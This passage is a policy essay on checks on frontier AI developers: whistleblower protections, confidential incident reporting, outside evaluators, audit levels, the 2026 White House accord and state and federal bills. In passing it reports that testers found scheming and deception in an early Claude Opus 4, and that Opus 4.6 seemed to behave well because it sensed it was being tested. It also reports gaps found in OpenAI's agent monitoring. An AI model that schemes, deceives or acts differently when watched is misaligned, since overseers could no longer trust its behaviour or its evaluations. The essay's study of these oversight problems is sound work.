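| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 16% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% | 9% |
| The press | 13% | 24% |
| Auditors | 11% | 7% |
| The SEC | 7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11% | 8% |

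Employees exposed 26 frauds, as many as auditors and the SEC combined. Dyck and colleagues argue that this is mainly because employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to look for it. Employees' true share may be higher, because insiders may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who exposed frauds. But the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how often employees knew about a fraud and said nothing.

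Employees would probably matter more in exposing AI hazards than in exposing corporate fraud. Analysts and short sellers exposed over a quarter of the frauds, and they work largely from published accounts and industry trends. AI developers publish no comparable figures about the hazards of their models.

Most of the employees who spoke up suffered for it. In 37 per cent of the employee cases the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who were publicly named, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of Time magazine, but his co-workers shunned him and he said he would not blow the whistle again. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within months, compared with about 15 per cent when someone else outside the company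 exposed it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also banned retaliation against employees who report fraud at listed companies. After it passed, the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Only 38 of the cases came after the act, so the fall may be due to chance, but the figures show no sign that the protection helped. Officials also read the law narrowly. By 2010, according to two senators who had written the provision, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed parent. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite this narrow reading as a warning about how a law on AI should define the people it covers.

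### Paying people to report

American law also rewards some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, which Congress strengthened in 1986, someone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money.

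In the year to September 2025, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits. Settlements and judgments under the act exceeded $6.8 billion, also a record, and more than $5.3 billion of that came from whistleblowers' suits, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government has not collected all of the $6.8 billion. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, including a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug maker Janssen.

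Dyck and colleagues used the act to test whether money makes employees more willing to speak. Health care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often claim a reward. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41 per cent) but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14 per cent). The gap remained when they allowed for how heavily the government regulates an industry and how many layers of management its companies have. Seventeen cases are not many, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The three rewards in the sample that had already been settled were also very large, at $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

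The study found no sign that rewards attract the false accusations their opponents expect. By its counts, 13 of 30 shareholder suits in health care (43 per cent) ended in dismissal or a small settlement, compared with 58 per cent elsewhere. (The paper gives 37 per cent for health care, which does not match those counts.) This is an indirect test, because shareholders, not employees, filed the suits.

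The SEC's reward programme, which Congress created in 2010, gives better evidence on poor-quality tips. People whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips that year, including about 12,000 from two people. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, refused 275 and barred five from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims. So an open channel with rewards attracts many useless tips, but they mostly take up the agency's time and do little harm to innocent companies.

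The SEC programme also depends on how actively the agency enforces the law. Awards fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to $60 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (Outten & Golden, 2026). *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards more than doubled the following year, but in August *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) had found total payouts only marginally higher. The agency seems to have paid more people smaller sums. Over the same year, the money it obtained from enforcement fell to about $1.1 billion, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (WilmerHale, 2026), which leaves less money for future awards.

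The False Claims Act is less vulnerable to government inaction, because whistleblowers can pursue their suits without the government. In fiscal 2025, 43 per cent of the money from whistleblowers' suits came from cases the government had not joined, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025*. Much of that share came from the Janssen verdict.

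Neither scheme would transfer easily to AI safety, because both pay a share of the money recovered. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The largest reward would therefore be about six months' pay, and few would risk their careers for that. There would also be no penalty to share if a danger broke no law. A reward scheme for AI would need either much larger fines or a fixed payment from a public fund, which could also cover warnings that prevented harm.

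### Reporting without punishment

The objection that distrust spoils good conduct has a practical form in safety work. If people can be punished for anything they admit, they stop admitting things, and the overseer learns less than before. Aviation has dealt with this problem the longest.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened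 in 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, add the account to a public database and warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards. The person who sent the report gets a stamped slip as proof that they filed it.

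The immunity is limited. The FAA may not use a report against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

- the pilot reported within ten days
- the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

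NASA has received about two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will disclose mistakes in an industry with strict inspectors. Enforcement may even have encouraged reporting. In the 1980s the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft that flew too close together. The sociologist Michal Tamuz found in 1987 that reports to NASA then rose, apparently because people who expected to be caught wanted the protection that reporting gave them. The scheme therefore works for selfish pilots as well as conscientious ones.

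NASA's confidential reporting system can pass on a warning but cannot make anyone act on it. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an American captain reported through it that the aircraft's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient", but the MAX stayed in service.

An AI version of NASA's reporting system would fill a gap. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers harms from systems already in use but not near misses. They propose that developers report near misses to governments and to one another, and that only developers who contribute receive the others' reports. This gives companies a reason to take part, but they still choose what to report. Under NASA's model, an engineer who saw a test go wrong could report it directly.

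Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so removing the names usually hides who wrote a report. At a frontier developer, perhaps five people know about a particular failed test, and their employer could easily guess which of them reported it. To protect them, the body receiving reports might have to withhold details for months, or publish only patterns drawn from several companies.

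The other difference is that pilots mostly report their own honest mistakes, whereas the worst thing an AI employee could reveal is a deliberate decision by management. Immunity is appropriate for an engineer who misconfigured a test environment, but not for the company, which could then escape penalties by reporting its own violations. Confidential reports of accidents and near misses can therefore be kept separate from punishment. When an employee reports deliberate concealment, the regulator has to be able to act on the report, so the employee needs protection from the employer.

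### What AI employees can safely disclose

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

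In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they worried about were not illegal.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with part of this. A frontier developer may not punish or silence an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who discovers the same danger has only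 California's general protection for reporting violations of the law.

The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and job applicants. Anyone can use the channel, but European law will rarely help an engineer fired by a Californian company. California's SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the authorities employees may report to.

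There is no equivalent federal law. Senators of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The bill would give employees and contractors who suffered retaliation their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive those rights.

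The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader discussion draft from June, contains similar remedies. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law. It may cover other dangers, but only through its reference to a statute written for civil servants. It would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, possibly including the protections in SB 53.

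The table compares the rules in force with the Senate bill.

| Disclosure | California | EU | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee tells a regulator that the developer is breaking an AI law | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for federal law |
| An employee reports a severe danger that breaks no specific rule | Only safety staff, and only for catastrophic risks | Often, because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce severe risks | Only if the developer failed to "appropriately respond" |
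| An outside tester reports what a developer did | No | Probably, if the tester works for a contractor | No |
| An employee warns the press | No | If official channels have failed or the danger is imminent | No |

Gitau and colleagues, who support the Senate bill, want Congress to remove the condition about the developer's response. Under that condition, a company could point to almost any measure it had taken, and the employee would have to prove the measure inadequate before getting protection. This is a strong objection because employees often dispute whether the company's response was adequate.

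Their proposal to protect warnings to the public is harder to judge. Publication could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but it is the only option left for an employee who has reported to a regulator that did nothing. Their draft would protect public warnings only if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. It would not protect the disclosure of classified information, and excluding instructions for causing harm would also be sensible.

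Fear of losing money or immigration status could keep employees silent even where the law protects what they say. American courts have not settled whether lost pay includes unvested equity. Many researchers also hold visas that depend on their employer, so they could lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. The Senate bill addresses neither problem explicitly.

Outside testers have the weakest position in American law. A tester may see that a developer published only the favourable results, or set up a test to make the model look less capable than it was. The tester usually works for a separate organisation, so a ban on punishing employees does not stop the developer from cutting off the tester's access.

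## Outside testing that AI developers agree to

Outside testers of frontier models mostly work by invitation, and their access varies widely. Those with the least access send prompts to a nearly finished model and study the answers. Others may also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, examine its internal workings, or go through the company's records and question its staff. Testers who can only send prompts can learn what a model is able to do, but not whether the company left an earlier, worse result out of its safety report.

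### Who tests, and on what terms

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models work on their own and whether they might escape human control. It runs on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models and computing credits. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 about four weeks before release, on condition that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approve the report. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) came from deeper access. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents and found gaps in it.

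Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people who build or use them. It started on philanthropic grants and also does paid work for companies. Apollo Research (2026) says that several developers have voluntarily provided early access to new models. Apollo's findings usually appear in the safety report that the developer writes and publishes.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies funded by taxpayers, so developers can't cut their funding. But they depend on developers for access. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let the British institute test their models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements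 with CAISI, which then had a different name.

| Tester | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Usually some weeks; ongoing at Anthropic since October 2026 | Varies: OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5 report, while Anthropic gave up its veto in October 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Donors and clients | Days or weeks before a release, often to an early version | Mostly the developer |
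| UK AI Security Institute | British government | By agreement, before and after release | The institute publishes selected results and holds back sensitive details |
| CAISI | American government | By agreement, before and after release | CAISI publishes selected results |

None of the four can stop a release. In May 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further, concluded from its own tests that the problem was largely fixed, and released the final version, which Apollo did not evaluate.

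Anthropic may well have been right about the final version, and it did publish Apollo's advice. But a developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes a test can end up with one that is merely good at passing that test. To take invented figures, suppose a test misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, and a developer submits five dangerous versions in turn. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know how many versions outsiders tested, and whether they tested the one that the company released.

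Developers have acted quickly when flaws were easy to fix. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Similarly, public bodies mostly accept ombudsmen's recommendations unless they are very expensive. No outside tester has yet published a finding that made a leading developer abandon a major model.

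Outside testers can be short of time even when a developer is willing to be tested. Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. The model's responses so often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test that its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment. AISI, the British institute, has also noted that any independent evaluation is only a snapshot of a system.

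### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic changed its terms markedly in the autumn of 2026. METR had already agreed, on the old terms, to review part of the company's internal risk report from August, and published the review on 20 October. METR's team saw only the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit. Still, a reviewer who reads only the company's own report can find weak arguments in it but has little chance of noticing what it omits.

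In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that a METR team had started. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

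Employee-like access makes deception harder because a company that wants to mislead someone using the same internal tools as its staff must also mislead much of its staff or persuade them to keep quiet. The company could still confine a damaging result to a small team. The power to redact also matters a great deal if the company alone decides what counts as sensitive, as the European Commission's refusal to release X's risk assessment showed.

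Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and acknowledged, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. By that standard, a nonprofit that accepts no fees looks better placed than Accenture, which has an incentive to keep its client, much as Andersen did.

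Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. The complaint about staff is fair. The FAA's Boeing office had more than 40 people and still lost track of MCAS, while METR has six people inside a company whose products change every few weeks.

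The comparison with banks also supports Gyges. A bank supervisor has a legal right to work on site and inspect the bank's records, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who, despite their powers, still deferred too much to the banks they worked in. Evaluators who share offices and tools with a developer's staff face the same pressure to defer, but lack a bank supervisor's legal powers.

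Evelyn Aswad, a law professor who has served on Meta's Oversight Board, raises similar doubts. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all. Meta could leave its cross-check programme out of what it told that board because the board had no way to look for itself. METR's team can look for itself, which is a large improvement, but only while Anthropic lets it stay. A multi-year contract that Anthropic could end only for published reasons would remove part of this objection without any new law.

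### Ties between evaluators and developers

Some critics think METR would be compromised under any contract because of its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. In a sweeping attack posted on X, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation. He claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of the network of organisations around METR. By his account, METR cannot risk harming Anthropic and is in effect on its payroll.

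The payroll claim goes too far, because a company does not control the money of a foundation that owns its shares. Bass also accuses the same network of exaggerating the dangers of AI, which would tend to make METR judge Anthropic's models harshly. Bass argues that alarm suits Anthropic too, since it makes the models sound powerful and brings regulation that the company can shape. But then a mild report and an alarming one would both confirm the theory, and it is hard to say what would count against it. Still, whatever anyone's motives, an evaluator's readers should know if its funders have a large stake in a developer.

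Personal ties are better documented, because METR discloses them. Gyges quotes a report in which METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

If applied strictly, the accountants' rule might exclude many of the people who can do this work, because the field is small and its members tend to know one another. METR could still keep staff with close ties to a company off reviews of that company. A government institute could also repeat a sample of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' work in Gujarat. These repeat checks would also help with the problem of a shared outlook, provided the institute did not recruit from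 the same circle.

### What an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of how much confidence an outside examination deserves. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI on policy and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

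| Level | How the auditor works | Possible now? | If the developer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best of current practice | The lie may well succeed |
| AAL-2 | Sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The lie is harder to sustain |
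| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet | Some deception could still succeed |
| AAL-4 | Takes the least for granted | Not yet | The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter |

Only AAL-4 fully accounts for the possibility that a developer is dishonest, and nobody can yet carry it out. The IAEA has planned its inspections around possible concealment for decades, but it counts a physical material, while an AI auditor has to establish things like whether staff ran a test properly. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, because METR no longer depends on a document that Anthropic prepared for it. The lower levels are still worth having, because a developer's claims face more cross-checks at AAL-2 than at AAL-1, and each additional person needed to maintain a lie could become a whistleblower.

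Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how the company allocates its computing power and to read the records of its safety decisions. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions they depend on, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. A body like the PCAOB would inspect the auditors under government-approved standards.

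Several co-authors work at METR and Apollo, which would gain business or influence if auditing spread. Most of the proposals would burden auditors, though, and they respond closely to what went wrong at Andersen and KPMG. The weak spot is that the plan can go ahead with developers still paying for their own audits, although Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that there are no settled rules for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, as there are for auditing financial accounts. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, and thinks that standards cannot develop while outsiders have to rely on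 someone's private judgement. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Cotra is right about the central judgement, whether a model is safe enough, but an auditor can already check plainer facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, on which version, and whether it reported all the results. These are close to the facts that Boeing's representatives knew and the FAA did not. The harder disagreement is over publicity. Anthropic argues that it must show some evidence only to evaluators because publishing it could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, whereas Cotra wants researchers at large to be able to examine it. Both could get much of what they want if evaluators published their full methods and reasoning and withheld only the dangerous details.

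### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, signed a two-page agreement. Its name reflects an order Trump signed the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates for these layers in early December.

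| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Watch what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
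| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company acts on them | The companies aim for a first compliance review by 31 January 2027 |

The accord's design looks much like what Congress required of listed companies after Enron, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors, but it has no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board or prison sentences. It creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

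The accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could comply with a thorough examination, and another with a narrow one by a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter standards, but the point is correct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addressed a very similar problem when it barred auditors from designing their clients' financial systems.

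The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. As Stan notes, the companies have promised only to hire them by December, so a signed contract would meet that deadline.

All six companies that signed the accord have publicly accepted that an outsider should check their controls, so none of them can now easily call such checks unreasonable. The accord's dates also make it easy to see who has failed to act. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But the accord binds only companies that chose to sign, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

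### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government has its own arrangement for reviewing new models. In late May 2026, Trump postponed a ceremony for an executive order on AI oversight because of concerns about the policy, then signed a similar order on 2 June, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026). The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which the administration completed in August but did not publish.

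On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems, and argues that the framework should be public. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.)

Some secrecy would be sensible. KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists is a good reason not to tell developers which tests are coming, and publishing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might itself be dangerous. Neither reason justifies keeping the rules of the process secret, such as which models it covers and what officials do when one performs badly. While those rules stay secret, outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that passed a demanding review from one that passed an easy review or never took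 part.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes much further than the framework. It proposes legally required government testing of the most advanced models before release, along with independent assessments by qualified private bodies. The proposal is partly self-interested, because the rule would bind Microsoft's rivals too. But it fits the argument developers make when they drop a commitment, that none of them can stay careful unless the others do.

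### A standards body on the model of FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects and fines them, and can bar people from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Such a body can pay salaries closer to the industry's than a government agency can, which matters when the overseer lacks skilled staff.

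FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board reviewed how FINRA had missed the frauds run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. At least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford's investments between 2003 and 2005, but its examiners were unsure whether they had authority over those investments. The scheme ran until 2009 and cost investors billions. An AI standards body could fail in the same way if its remit covered only released models and the danger came from a model that a company used internally.

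FINRA does better at making misconduct visible. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history in its free database. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found from those records that 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. Prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. So an industry-funded body can publish facts that embarrass its members, although many offenders kept working in the industry despite publication.

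An AI body would have far fewer members than FINRA. If it had six large members, it might hesitate to punish one that supplied a sixth of its income, and those companies would also employ most of the experts who could write its rules. The law also generally requires a brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so it cannot resign over a ruling it dislikes, the way Ryanair left its complaints scheme.

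Forcing developers to accept a private body's decisions raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably may not use that much government power without supervision. If an AI standards body could block a model's release, a public regulator might therefore have to confirm each decision, and would need enough expertise to evaluate it. The same problem would arise if the government licensed private verifiers and let them make the final decision.

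## Outside verification required by law: the FRONTIER Act and the state laws

In the United States, a frontier developer can end most outside testing by withdrawing its consent. Three states have passed laws that bind the largest developers, and one of them, Illinois, will require outside audits. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by making the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses whether a developer controls its risks adequately. The IVO would only report, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to restrict a model, which avoids the constitutional problem of giving a private body the final decision.

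### What the states require

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and update it yearly; report on new or modified models before releasing them | Every year from 2028 |

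The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

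In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind SB 53. California trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify their claims. So far the state has relied more on trust than on verification. SB 53 does not require developers to give anyone access to check their claims. California learned of OpenAI's undisclosed incidents through an investigation rather than through SB 53's reporting rules. Singer and colleagues concede that California needs a stronger system of assessment and fuller reports of serious incidents.

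Connecticut and California have also passed laws on IVOs. Connecticut's spring 2026 law creates a multi-year pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A company with a certificate from one of them would have an advantage in court but could still lose, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An earlier version, which the nonprofit Fathom supported, would have let developers earn protection from some lawsuits. Under the final text, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court (GovBuddy,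 *SB 813*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI to join a state register first.

The more a certificate protects a company in court, the more the company gains from choosing a lenient IVO. California's final text limits this incentive because a court can give little weight to a certificate from an IVO with a poor reputation.

### A federal bill with two kinds of examination

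Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It replaced the much longer Great American AI Act, the discussion draft they had released in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Neither committee had acted on it by early September. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

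The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
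| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out two gaps in these definitions. A company that spent far more than $10 billion before it had much revenue would escape the top tier, because the bill requires both conditions. And the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The second gap would grow as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

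The yearly audit for large developers checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Such an audit could have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI itself decided what its framework meant. A developer could make the audit easier to pass by writing a vaguer framework, but there would be limits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

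The auditor would have a right to unredacted records and could question staff, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. A developer has good reason to protect details that would help an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues accept on-site reading for the most sensitive material. But the bill does not limit the restrictions to such material. PCAOB inspectors check an accounting firm by reading its working papers. An auditor who can take few notes will have few working papers, so nobody could later establish whether the audit had been thorough.

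### How an IVO would assess a developer

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could approve it only after finding that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. Each very large developer would then have to hire a licensed IVO of its choice within a year after the first IVO with room for a client received a licence. The bill sets no deadline for granting that licence, so an Under Secretary could keep the scheme from starting by never granting one.

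An IVO would assess whether the developer had kept its promises and whether its precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, committing serious wrongdoing without human oversight, or escaping control.

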